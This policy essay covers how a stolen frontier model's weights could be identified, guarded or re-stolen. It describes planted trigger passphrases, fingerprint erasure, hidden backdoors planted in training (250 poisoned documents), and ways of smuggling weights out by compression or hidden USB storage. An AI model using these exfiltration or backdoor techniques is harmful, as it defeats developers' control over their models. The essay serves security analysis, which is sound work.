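On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller Alibaba model. The dispute was over whether Huawei had passed off Alibaba's work as its own. Nobody alleged a break-in, because Qwen was an open-weight model.

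The group's paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used a very simple measure. Each layer of a model has four tables for attention, the step that relates the tokens in a text to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each table, which gave them four curves running through the layers of the model. They then rescaled the curves to the same average and spread and calculated how closely those of the two models moved together:

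ρ = corr(Ŝ_A, Ŝ_B)

Here Ŝ_A and Ŝ_B are the rescaled curves of models A and B. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations ran from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had copied the weights into a larger model made of many experts and continued training.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying in a statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had respected the licences. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Its author was hard to identify, but claimed to be a Korean student at the University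 of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost.

The measure has weaknesses. It reduces each layer's table of millions of numbers to a single number, so each curve has only 48 points. The main comparison covered just 12 models. Different Qwen models had correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 with each other, so similar training methods might produce a correlation almost as high as Pangu's. Zhang objects that such fingerprints cannot be used to reconstruct how one model came from another, and that earlier work lacked a proper measure of statistical significance.

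Zhang's own test, published in August 2025, supported the accusation much more strongly. Pangu and Qwen had 101,486 tokens in common, and their embedding tables had 5,120 columns each. The formula implies that unrelated tables that wide would almost never score above about 280, but these scored 3,862. The calculated probability of such a high score by coincidence is about 1 in 10^3,222,373, though Zhang warns that rounding errors make such extreme figures unreliable. An error of a few per cent could not explain the gap between 280 and 3,862.

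The test cannot show which of two related models came first. Zhang relied on release dates for that, since Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu. Huawei issued its denial before this second analysis.

This case was easy to investigate because anyone could download both models and repeat the calculations. If a state used stolen weights in secret, perhaps only the thief and the developer would have the files, and outsiders would have to trust someone else's result.

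### Asking the model questions

A developer can test a suspect model just by sending it questions, especially if the developer prepared before the theft. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer train its own model to give a specific reply to a secret passphrase. The developer can later send the passphrase to the suspect model and check for that reply.

The reply is hard to remove by accident. *FPEdit* (2025) plants triggers by changing a small part of the model's weights. Nearly all the triggers still worked after the weights were rounded to fewer bits. When the researchers merged the marked model with an unmarked one, 99 to 100 per cent of the triggers worked as long as the marked model made up at least 80 per cent of the mixture. The success rate fell to 58 per cent when the marked model made up 70 per cent. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) plants triggers differently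 and reports that most marked models kept them after further training on two public datasets.

Even a success rate of 58 per cent would be enough for the developer. If an unrelated model has a chance *r* of giving the planted reply to any one trigger, and the triggers are independent, its chance of getting at least *m* out of *k* right is approximately

P = C(k, m) × r^m

where C(*k*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* triggers from *k*. With *r* at one in a thousand, six correct replies out of ten would happen by chance about twice in 10^16 tries.

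Deliberate removal is a greater danger. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists MEraser, a method built to erase fingerprints. The thief state can also filter incoming questions and block any trigger it has seen. Developers can prepare for this by planting many triggers and using each only once. Researchers have put more than 24,000 triggers into a single 8-billion-parameter model without making it less useful.

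A developer that planted nothing in its model may still be able to test a suspect model using the secret order of its own training data. Models tend to retain later training data better than earlier data, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) bases a test on this. The developer takes examples from its training data, uses the suspect model's responses to estimate the probability the model assigns to each, and checks whether these probabilities are higher for examples that came later in training. If the developer shuffled its data at random, a model trained by someone else should show no such pattern.

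A very weak correlation is enough if there are many examples. For a correlation *ρ* over *N* examples, the standard score is about *ρ* × √*N*. With 100,000 examples and a correlation of only 0.02, the score is 6.3. Chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in a billion tries. In tests on more than 40 retrained versions of small open models, the probability of a coincidence was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases.

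Other tests need no secret at all. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same random prompts to two models and counts how often they choose the same next token:

μ = (number of matching tokens) / (number of prompts)

It then checks whether μ is higher than chance would explain. More than 90 per cent of the links it reported were real, and it found over 80 per cent of the links that existed. These rates are useful for screening many models but too low for accusing a government, because up to one accusation in ten would be false.

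Such a test needs few questions. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models' answers change when the tester swaps letters in the prompt. It uses four prompts, each in its original form and four altered forms, and collects ten answers to each form, for a total of 200 answers from each model. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but it needs the original model's probabilities for each possible next token, which the developer has and an outsider may not. *Stemma* assumes that whoever runs the suspect model does not alter it or its interface to evade the test.

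Similar answers may also come from distillation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeaFBench, a common benchmark for these tests, which includes distilled models among the relatives a good test should find. That makes sense for protecting copyright, but a state accused of theft on such evidence could reply that it had only trained on answers from the developer's model. A planted trigger is better evidence because a distiller is unlikely to have entered the secret passphrase and collected the reply.

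The models in LeaFBench have at most 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 200 times that many. Yoon and colleagues expect their weight test to work better on larger models, but few outsiders can try any of these methods on a closed frontier model.

### What each side is missing

The developer has the original weights, the triggers and the training order, but it has no access to the thief's data centre. An onlooker may have that access but does not have the original weights. If the developer sells the model as a service, the onlooker can compare the two models' answers, but not their weights. It cannot compare answers if the thief took a model that the developer had not yet released.

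| What an onlooker has | What it can establish alone | What the developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, or their hash | That a large model is there, and perhaps its design | Near-certain identification |
| A chat account | Similar answers to those of a public service | Secret triggers and the training order |
| A log of questions and answers | What the model is for and roughly how capable it is | Comparison with its own model; weak unless the log is long |
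| Configuration files and tokenizer | The model's size, structure and vocabulary | Confirmation of details it never published |
| Internal messages | The origin, if somebody mentions it | Dates and file names that fit its own records |

The two sides would have to exchange little data. Zhang's test needs only the embedding table, and in principle only somewhat more rows of it than it has columns. For a table with 5,120 columns, 10,000 rows at two bytes per number come to about 100 megabytes. An onlooker could copy that much from a network where moving a terabyte would set off alarms. Nobody could run the model with those rows alone, so the developer could give the same rows of its own table to a friendly government in advance. The onlooker could then make the comparison without telling the developer what it had found.

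The measure from the Pangu dispute is smaller still, at 192 numbers (four for each of 48 layers). An intruder who can run a program on the right machine could calculate them there and take away only the result. That would be enough to decide whether a riskier but more reliable test was worthwhile.

Configuration files are weaker evidence, because companies copy each other's published designs. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have similar designs, yet Zhang found no link between their weights. A match is stronger evidence when it involves something the developer never published, such as an odd number of experts or an unusual way of assigning tokens to them. Tokenizers also overlap for innocent reasons, since most contain the same common English words. But a list of special tokens that includes the name of a company's unreleased tool would be hard to explain.

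Internal messages may be the best evidence an onlooker can get without help. An engineer who asks a colleague how to load "the American model" reveals the model's origin, and the onlooker needs no mathematics to understand the message. But such a message could be wrong or part of a deception, or it might refer to an open-weight model that the state downloaded legally. A careful intelligence service would therefore want a technical match as well.

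A match also doesn't show who stole the weights. The state might have bought them from criminals, much as A. Q. Khan's customers bought centrifuge designs, or received them from an ally. The developer's records would have to connect the state to the theft.

Even a developer that is certain the model is its own may struggle to convince others, because it won't publish its weights for them to check. It could demonstrate a trigger in public, but the thief state could say that the developer found an odd reply first and then invented the passphrase story. One way to guard against this is to deposit a hash of the full list of triggers with an outside party before any theft. When the developer later reveals the list, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the one deposited.

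### Why a secret model is harder to recognise

If a thief state published the stolen weights or sold access to the model, the developer could test it the same day. Banerjee thinks the company could easily recognise its own model, and that the diplomatic damage of being identified as the thief gives states a reason not to release a stolen model. A state would probably also lose money on a public service, because it would be competing with a developer that has more accelerators. So a state has little to gain from public use, which is the easiest kind to detect.

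The developer cannot ask the first question in a closed network. The thief state's administrators also control what users can type, and a sudden series of strange passphrases in the logs might lead them to an informant. But secrecy also helps an onlooker, because a state that expects no outsider to see the model has less reason to disguise it, so the weights may match the originals exactly.

Once the model spreads through ministries, an official with a chat account can test it by typing one passphrase and remembering the reply. Ordinary users, who seemed hardly worth recruiting in the earlier estimate of informants, could therefore prove a theft. If the developer has planted thousands of trigger passphrases, a spy service can give each informant a different one, so that an informant who gets caught reveals only that one. This works only if the developer or its government already suspects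 the theft and can reach somebody inside.

### When a state's models suddenly improve

Without access to the model, outsiders may notice only that a state's AI has become much better. Theft could explain this, but so could a new training method, more accelerators or distillation from foreign models. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much such a jump should change an observer's mind:

odds of theft after the jump = odds before × (chance of a jump with theft ÷ chance of a jump without theft)

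Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a theft at 5 per cent (all the figures here are invented). If a visible jump follows 60 per cent of thefts and occurs 20 per cent of the time when there has been no theft, seeing one triples the odds of theft but raises the probability to only about 14 per cent. Six correct replies to ten secret triggers would raise it to near certainty, because an unrelated model would almost never get that many right.

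The jump may not even appear, because a state that uses the stolen model for hacking or weapons research has no reason to let its public models improve. Outsiders would see only the results of that work. They might notice that the state's hackers were finding more software flaws without knowing whether the cause was a stolen model, a domestic one or a larger staff.

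## Can the thief state close itself off, and what does that cost?

The thief state has warning of an attack that the developer may not have had. Its hackers know how they got in and what the developer failed to notice, and its leaders can expect the developer's government to look for the weights and perhaps attack the machines that run them. The state therefore has good reason to lock the model away, and an authoritarian state can do so without its engineers' consent. If it does this well, stealing the weights could leave it harder to spy on than before.

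### A forecast of a locked-down China

Dean gives the most detailed version of this argument. His April 2025 forecast imagines a race between the United States and China, and grades the protection of weights from 1 to 5 on a scale adapted from RAND's. At level 4, the holder has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its weights through a two-month attempt that a leading intelligence service runs as an ordinary operation, with about 100 people and $10 million. At level 5, the attacker is one of the world's most capable states, making a top-priority effort with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

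The leading Chinese company starts far behind in security. Dean puts it at 0.5 at the end of 2024, when the leading American company is at 2.2, because a company that publishes its weights has little reason to guard them. Around mid-2026, China starts to merge its AI companies into one national project and protect it, mainly out of fear of American sabotage. By early 2027, it is moving staff into a single air-gapped zone near its largest data centre. China steals the American weights at about the same time. The theft intensifies the race, so China watches its staff more closely and limits what each of them can see. The Americans have data centres in many places and take longer to secure them.

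Dean concludes that China reaches level 5 "a few months earlier than the US in late 2027". China's lead is smaller in his own figures, which put it ahead by 4.2 to 3.8 in April 2027 and by 4.6 to 4.3 in August, but put both countries at 5 in December. China's defences also fail to stop sabotage. Dean expects American attacks to slow Chinese AI research by 40 per cent in December 2027, and Chinese attacks to slow American research by only 5 per cent, because the American AI systems are much better at hacking. This doesn't contradict his claim that the weights are safe, since an attacker can ruin a training run without taking any file out, but it does mean that the thief state still has rivals in its networks despite its strong defences.

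Some of the forecast rests on small polls of security specialists. In January 2025, ten of them estimated the chance that 200 top researchers in a government AI project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. They put it at 51 per cent for an American project and 32 per cent for a Chinese one. Under the earlier formula for informants, 32 per cent means about 0.2 per cent per person, less than half of Dean's starting rate for the American company. The same ten gave a 47 per cent chance that Washington would learn of a theft within a month. Dean adjusted this upwards to get his one-month assumption, so that assumption does have a source, though a weak one.

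At another workshop, in November 2024, 15 of 27 participants disagreed that a government could bring a whole AI programme to level 5 in under six months, even with more than $100 billion and the highest priority. Dean allows about a year to get from level 3 to level 5, and in his scenario China has already started improving its security when it steals the weights. A state that starts only after the theft could be exposed for about a year, and a rival that got in during that time might be hard to remove.

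Events up to late 2026 only partly fit the forecast. In July 2026, about when Dean expected China to be merging its companies, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download. That doesn't look like a secretive national project, though China could have a separate one. But the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

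### Can rivals see inside anyway?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from nearly the opposite premise. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state dares to pursue AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. This works only if states can discover each other's projects and damage them, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think both are relatively easy. To spy on most AI companies, they write, a state needs only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program.

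They also doubt that a state could protect a large project by burying it. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be nearly impossible. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and insiders would still be a danger afterwards.

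These objections concern the world's largest supercomputers, but a state needs only a few servers to run stolen weights. The premise of Hendrycks and colleagues applies much better to a state that uses the stolen model as the starting point for a huge research programme, as China does in Dean's scenario.

Critics doubt that rivals can see well even into large projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Chinese AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because the leading companies have close ties to a government that faces few legal limits on watching its own citizens. The article also points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. But DeepSeek had been publishing its models and methods, so the surprise suggests that American agencies weren't paying enough attention.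 It is weak evidence of whether they could have infiltrated a secret project.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to build superhuman AI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax" and that fixing it soon would slow the companies down. They also argue that a state that hardens its project and refuses all transparency confirms its rivals' suspicions. A thief state that visibly fortifies a site therefore draws its rivals' attention to that site.

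Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the arguments on whether a state under attack could continue its work. It might be able to do so in hardened data centres or by spreading the work over many sites, but this could take so much time and money that its rival catches up. Delaney also describes a cheaper attack, in which a rival plants hidden malicious code in a model during training, or merely claims to have done so, and the state can no longer trust the model with military work. A thief state would find such a claim especially hard to dismiss, because it didn't train the model and has no record of the training.

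### What crosses an air gap

An air gap prevents a rival from reaching the model over the internet. The rival then needs a person or a device to cross the gap, as happened with Stuxnet, the best-known case.

Iran kept the control computers of its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz off the internet. Stuxnet, a program that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, got in anyway, probably on a USB stick or a service engineer's laptop. Security companies later traced its spread to five Iranian companies, several of which worked on industrial control systems. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

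Stuxnet shows that an air gap may not keep a small program out, but it doesn't show that a rival could get a large file out. Stuxnet carried its own instructions, so it could do its damage without sending anything back. A rival that wants to copy the weights has to bring out more than a terabyte.

An air gap is much better at protecting the weights than at keeping the theft secret. ProjectSauron, the careful spying tool mentioned earlier, could get data out of isolated networks by reserving a few hundred megabytes of hidden space on USB sticks that people carried between isolated and connected computers. At 300 megabytes a trip, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 5,200 trips, but a screenshot, a list of users or the hash of the weights would fit in one.

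How much the state loses by closing itself off depends on how it uses the model. A hacking cell loses little unless it wants the model to direct attacks itself. Researchers have to bring their code and data into the closed network, and they cannot connect the model to a distant computing cluster unless they extend the network to it.

To let ministries use the model, the state needs a second, closed network with separate terminals in every office. Officials will want to move documents from their ordinary computers to the closed ones and bring the answers back. If they use USB sticks, they expose the network to the method that Stuxnet and ProjectSauron exploited. The state can restrict transfers to a few supervised machines, but officials will then use the model less. Firms with foreign customers would probably have to do without the model.

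### Fewer people, each knowing less

A smaller staff gives a rival fewer people to recruit, as the earlier estimate of informants showed, and the state can watch the remaining people more closely. The Chinese company in Dean's forecast can cut its staff because AI systems are doing most of the research by then. A state whose stolen model is not yet that capable still needs engineers to adapt it, so excluding any of them slows the work.

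Vetting the model's staff also produces files that the thief state has to guard almost as carefully as the model. Such files describe debts, relatives abroad and other weaknesses that a foreign recruiter looks for. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the federal government's background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China.

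Compartmentation limits how much damage one informant can do. The hackers don't need to know where the model runs, and the people who run the servers don't need to know where it came from. Most users don't need to know either. But some people have to work across these boundaries, including senior administrators and the head of the programme. Rules for ordinary staff did not stop Snowden, who was an administrator, or Khan, who ran a programme.

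Compartmentation harms research most. An engineer trying to find out why the model gives strange answers may need to know how the developer trained it or which files are missing. If only people in the hackers' compartment have that information, the engineer has to guess or ask someone to break the rules.

The model itself can also weaken compartmentation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), warns that an internal AI tool with access to many files may reveal secrets to users not allowed to see them. Analysts want a model partly because it can find connections across a large collection of documents. If a ministry gives the stolen model access to all its files, a rival who recruits one user or steals one password may be able to learn things that used to be kept in separate offices. The state can limit each user's copy to the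 files that user may read, but then the model will miss some of the connections.

This is one of the clearer ways the theft could expose older secrets. It could happen with any capable model, including one the state downloaded legally, but officials would be tempted to connect a better model to more files.

### Narrowing the way out

The state can also let people use the model from outside the data centre but limit how fast data can leave. Dean considers restricting fast connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching level 3.

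The limit works because answers are tiny compared with weights. In the earlier example with two servers, the answers totaled 147 tokens a second, or roughly 600 bytes a second at about four bytes per token. If the outgoing line could carry no more than this, a rival would need 84 years to send out the 1.56-terabyte file, even if it used the line's full capacity.

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights much less when many people use the model. DeepSeek's group of 144 accelerators produced about 266,000 tokens a second, or roughly one megabyte a second. A line that could carry all of those answers could carry a file the size of Kimi K3 in 17 days. In practice, the rival would need longer because it would have to hide the file among the answers. The state could also divide the service among many slow lines and watch each for unusual traffic.

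Researchers would notice the restriction more than ordinary users because they produce new versions of the model, each as large as the original, and may want to move them between sites. If the state exempts them, a rival could use the same fast connection. Limiting the connection also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive or sending a short message that reveals the theft.

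### Weights that only the chip can read

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use too. The file stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the hardware, which receives the key only after proving with a digital signature that it is genuine and running approved software. An administrator can start and stop the model but cannot read the weights.

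This would stop an intruder with an administrator's password from simply copying the file. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Both are listed as work still to do, which suggests that developers don't yet have these protections in full, and a thief state is unlikely to be far ahead of them.

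The signature depends on keys that the chip's manufacturer controls. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its accelerators since the H100, but a thief state hiding from American intelligence may not want to rely on an American company's keys. It could use domestic chips with similar features if it has them. Older accelerators, which might be all a state under export controls can get, often lack confidential computing.

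The protection is also weaker against people with physical access to the machines. In October 2025, American researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, and could then undermine Nvidia's protection too. A repair technician or a recruited administrator could in principle do the same.

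Encrypting the weights would slow the model somewhat but otherwise hardly affect users who only want answers. Researchers who study or retrain the model often need to inspect the weights directly, so the state would have to give them an unencrypted copy or make them work through approved programs. Encryption also wouldn't prevent the passphrase test described earlier, which needs only the model's answers.

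### Knowledge is harder to confine than weights

The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is mainly about algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such knowledge. All but six also apply to weights. The exceptions include drawing a secret out of someone in conversation, learning it from a former employee, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

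Weights are a file that the holder can keep on a few guarded servers, whereas an insight may be in the code, a design document, a slide and several people's heads at once. Protecting one of these places leaves the others open. A very valuable insight can also be small. Workshop participants noted that the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

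The experts judged that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could feasibly use some routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend more on the holder's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

A thief state that only runs the model has fewer insights to lose than the developer, because it never learned how to train the model. It gains some as its engineers work out the model's design and retrain it. The theft itself is also a secret, which the study doesn't cover but which leaks in the same ways. Any government, journalist or competitor can use news of the theft, whereas a rival needs computers, data and skilled staff to profit from a training method.

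At the two highest of the study's five security levels, an organisation would need isolated buildings shielded against stray electronic signals, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to change how an organisation works and to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does. Weights can be protected by restricting access to a few servers, but keeping an idea secret means restricting who can talk to whom.

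A government can impose these conditions more easily than a company can, because a company's engineers can leave for a competitor. But the conditions still slow research, and some of the best people may avoid the project. A hacking cell with a finished model can tolerate this, but a state that stole the weights to catch up in AI research would be giving up part of what it hoped to gain.

### How well do likely holders guard their systems?

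States don't always accept the drawbacks of closing themselves off, and there are many public examples of poor security among organisations that might hold stolen weights. But most involve ordinary companies and contractors, and only a few involve anything resembling a secret state cluster.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz needed only minutes to find a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for software, and any visitor had full control over its contents. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not tell whether anyone else had got in first. DeepSeek was a fast-growing company that published its weights, so the lapse is poor evidence of how a Chinese intelligence service would guard a stolen model, but better evidence of what could happen if the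 state gave the model to firms.

Contractors have lost secrets too. In February 2024, someone posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for the police and other state customers. The files included contracts, lists of victims and chats in which staff complained about their pay. Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted them. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* describes a similar leak from Knownsec, another Chinese security contractor. Knownsec had divided its work among units with narrow tasks, from developing hacking tools to managing large datasets, yet the leak revealed how the units worked together.

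Neither leak reveals much about the security of a guarded data centre. But if a state hired a company like i-Soon to steal the weights, one unhappy employee could expose the theft, however well the state later protected the file.

China has accused the United States of breaking into its research institutions. In September 2022, a Chinese government cybersecurity centre and the security company Qihoo 360 said the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. In December 2024, the national emergency response team blamed an American intelligence agency for an attack on an institute that designs advanced materials. The attackers allegedly used the server that distributed software updates. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long campaign against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official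 time. It said the intrusion began in 2022 through a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand of phone that staff used.

China has an interest in presenting itself as a victim, and outsiders have been able to check only parts of these accusations. But the accusations are plausible, given the NSA methods described in Snowden's documents. They also involve state research bodies, which resemble the places where stolen weights would likely be kept more than a start-up's website does. However, these bodies had staff with ordinary phones and connections to the outside, and a state could keep a secret model away from both.

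The largest alleged breach of this kind is that of the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a state facility with more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. Yee reports in CNN's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that a hacker claims to have taken more than ten petabytes of data. The seller, which calls itself FlamingChina, posted a sample on Telegram on 6 February 2026. According to BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History*, cybersecurity experts who saw samples thought they looked genuine, but no journalist has independently verified the theft and China has not acknowledged it.

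The evidence that the hackers took the full ten petabytes is thin. NetAskari, in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, examined the sample, a few gigabytes of reports, radar test data, and screenshots of the centre's directories and user credentials. NetAskari could not tell whether the hackers had everything they claimed or were trying to raise the price. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that several security researchers doubt that the leak is genuine. Moving ten petabytes would take about two and a half years at one gigabit a second, or three months at ten.

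The breach remains an allegation until better evidence appears. If the intruders took even a thousandth of the data claimed, they removed ten terabytes, enough for six copies of Kimi K3. That would be evidence that stolen weights are at risk if a state runs them at a shared computing centre, where thousands of outside clients need access. It would be weaker evidence about the risk at a separate, closed installation.

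The closest match to a secret state cluster is an isolated network that CIA developers used. In 2016, Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the agency, copied a large collection of hacking tools from it. The CIA learned of the loss about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material in March 2017. An internal review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The unit had put building hacking tools ahead of securing its own systems.

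The reviewers could only place the loss between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the network's records were poor. More than 20 copies of Kimi K3 would fit in 34 terabytes. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. Together with the Shadow Brokers' release of NSA tools, the case is strong evidence that a skilled hacking service can neglect its own security. An air gap did not help, because Schulte already had access to the network inside it.

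In September 2016, hackers took 235 gigabytes from South Korea's defence data centre, including plans for war with North Korea, according to a South Korean member of parliament. The government blamed the North. The military's internal network was supposed to be separate from the internet, but someone had left the two connected after maintenance work. Unlike a few USB sticks, such a connection could carry a whole model out of a closed network.

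A state with stolen weights on two servers has to choose between guarding the site heavily and keeping it inconspicuous. Guards and special construction make the site harder to enter but easier to notice, while an ordinary basement protects the weights only until a rival learns the address. Iran relied on secrecy to protect the records of its past nuclear weapons work, which it kept in a Tehran warehouse. The New York Times reported, from Israeli accounts, that Iran had not posted guards there around the clock because they might have drawn attention to the building. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke in and left the same night with tens of thousands of pages and more than 150 discs. Iran called the documents fake, but American and other Western officials accepted them as genuine.

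## Would a rival choose the thief's copy over other routes?

A rival has reason to go after the thief state's copy only if that copy is easier, quicker or safer to get than the alternatives. It could instead steal the weights from the developer, who still has them. It could also get much of the same capability without breaking in anywhere, by training its own model on the outputs of the developer's model or by waiting until someone publishes a model that is about as good. Israel, by contrast, raided the Tehran warehouse because it could not get Iran's nuclear records anywhere else.

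### Robbing the developer instead

Dean adapted his security scale from RAND's 2024 study, which sorts attackers into five levels by the people and money they can put into one operation:

| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or malicious insider | 10 | Up to $1 million |
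| 4 | Leading intelligence service, ordinary operation | 100 | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, top priority | 1,000 | Up to $1 billion |

A developer with level 3 security can probably stop a criminal syndicate but cannot be confident of stopping an intelligence service. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers have committed to protecting weights against syndicates and insiders, which corresponds roughly to level 3. A leading intelligence service would therefore have a fair chance of stealing weights from such a developer, as the thief state has already done in this case.

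So the thief's copy is the obvious choice for few rivals. A service at level 4 or 5 can steal the weights from the developer, and an attacker at level 3 or below would probably fail against both the developer and the thief. But RAND's levels measure general strength, and a service's access varies from place to place. One with long-standing informants in the thief state's ministries and nobody in San Francisco might find the thief's copy easier to steal.

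If a rival is also caught stealing the weights from the United States, Washington can charge its hackers and impose sanctions on its government. The thief state can hardly complain in public about the theft of a model it stole itself. It can still arrest informants and retaliate in secret, so the operation is no safer for the people who carry it out.

The thief's copy may also be more or less useful than the original. The thief state's engineers may already have written the missing software and worked out the conversation format, and a rival could take their notes along with the weights. But the thief state may have altered the model or left a doctored copy for intruders to find, so the rival would have to distrust the thief state as well as the original developer. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that Chinese officials already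 worry about hidden triggers in foreign models, and mentioned research in which 250 documents were enough to plant one.

### Getting the file out

From either holder, the rival has to move the file before anyone stops it. For a file of *S* bytes and a connection of *r* bits per second, copying takes

t = 8S / r

seconds. Two terabytes take about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second and just under two days at 100. A slow transfer is harder to spot on any given day, but it gives the defenders more days to spot it.

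*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the thief's chance of finishing. If the defenders have a chance *p* of detecting the theft on any one day, a thief who needs *T* days finishes with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 2 per cent, the thief has a 69 per cent chance of finishing the 18.5-day transfer and a 96 per cent chance of finishing the two-day one, though *p* would probably be higher for the faster transfer.

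The paper's main finding is that an attacker could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times before sending them, if it spends computing power restoring the model afterwards. In the paper's scenario of a closely watched server, this cuts the theft from months to days. Sending two terabytes at 10 megabits a second would take 18.5 days. A 16-fold reduction would cut that to 28 hours, and a 100-fold reduction would cut it to about four and a half hours.

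These are best cases. Brown and colleagues restored and tested only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the 16-fold setting, the smaller one lost 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. They compressed the larger one somewhat less but retrained it much less, and it scored 48.5 on the same test, compared with the figure of about 70 that Alibaba had reported for the original. They extrapolated their figures for bigger models from how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals.

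The savings also seem to assume a file that stores each weight at 16 bits. Kimi K3 already stores most of its weights at 4 bits, so its file would shrink by only 4 to 25 times. Leaking it over the narrow outgoing line described earlier would then take three to 21 years instead of 84. A thief state is still safe from copying over the network if it limits its connections this tightly, but not if it relies on noticing a transfer that lasts for weeks.

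### Learning from the answers

A rival can distill a model without breaking in, by training on answers from the developer's paid service. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that creating synthetic training data is a common use of distillation today. Companies also routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The companies allegedly took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024.

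The methods resemble large-scale fraud more than espionage. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists false accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and a grey market of "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. If the developer blocked one path, the system automatically switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

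SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1, and that its targets included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies presumably mean later versions of V3 and R1, because DeepSeek released the originals in December 2024 and January 2025, well before those two American models came out. Using a transfer station does not prove distillation. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, describes a much larger market in which ordinary Chinese developers use these services to get Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

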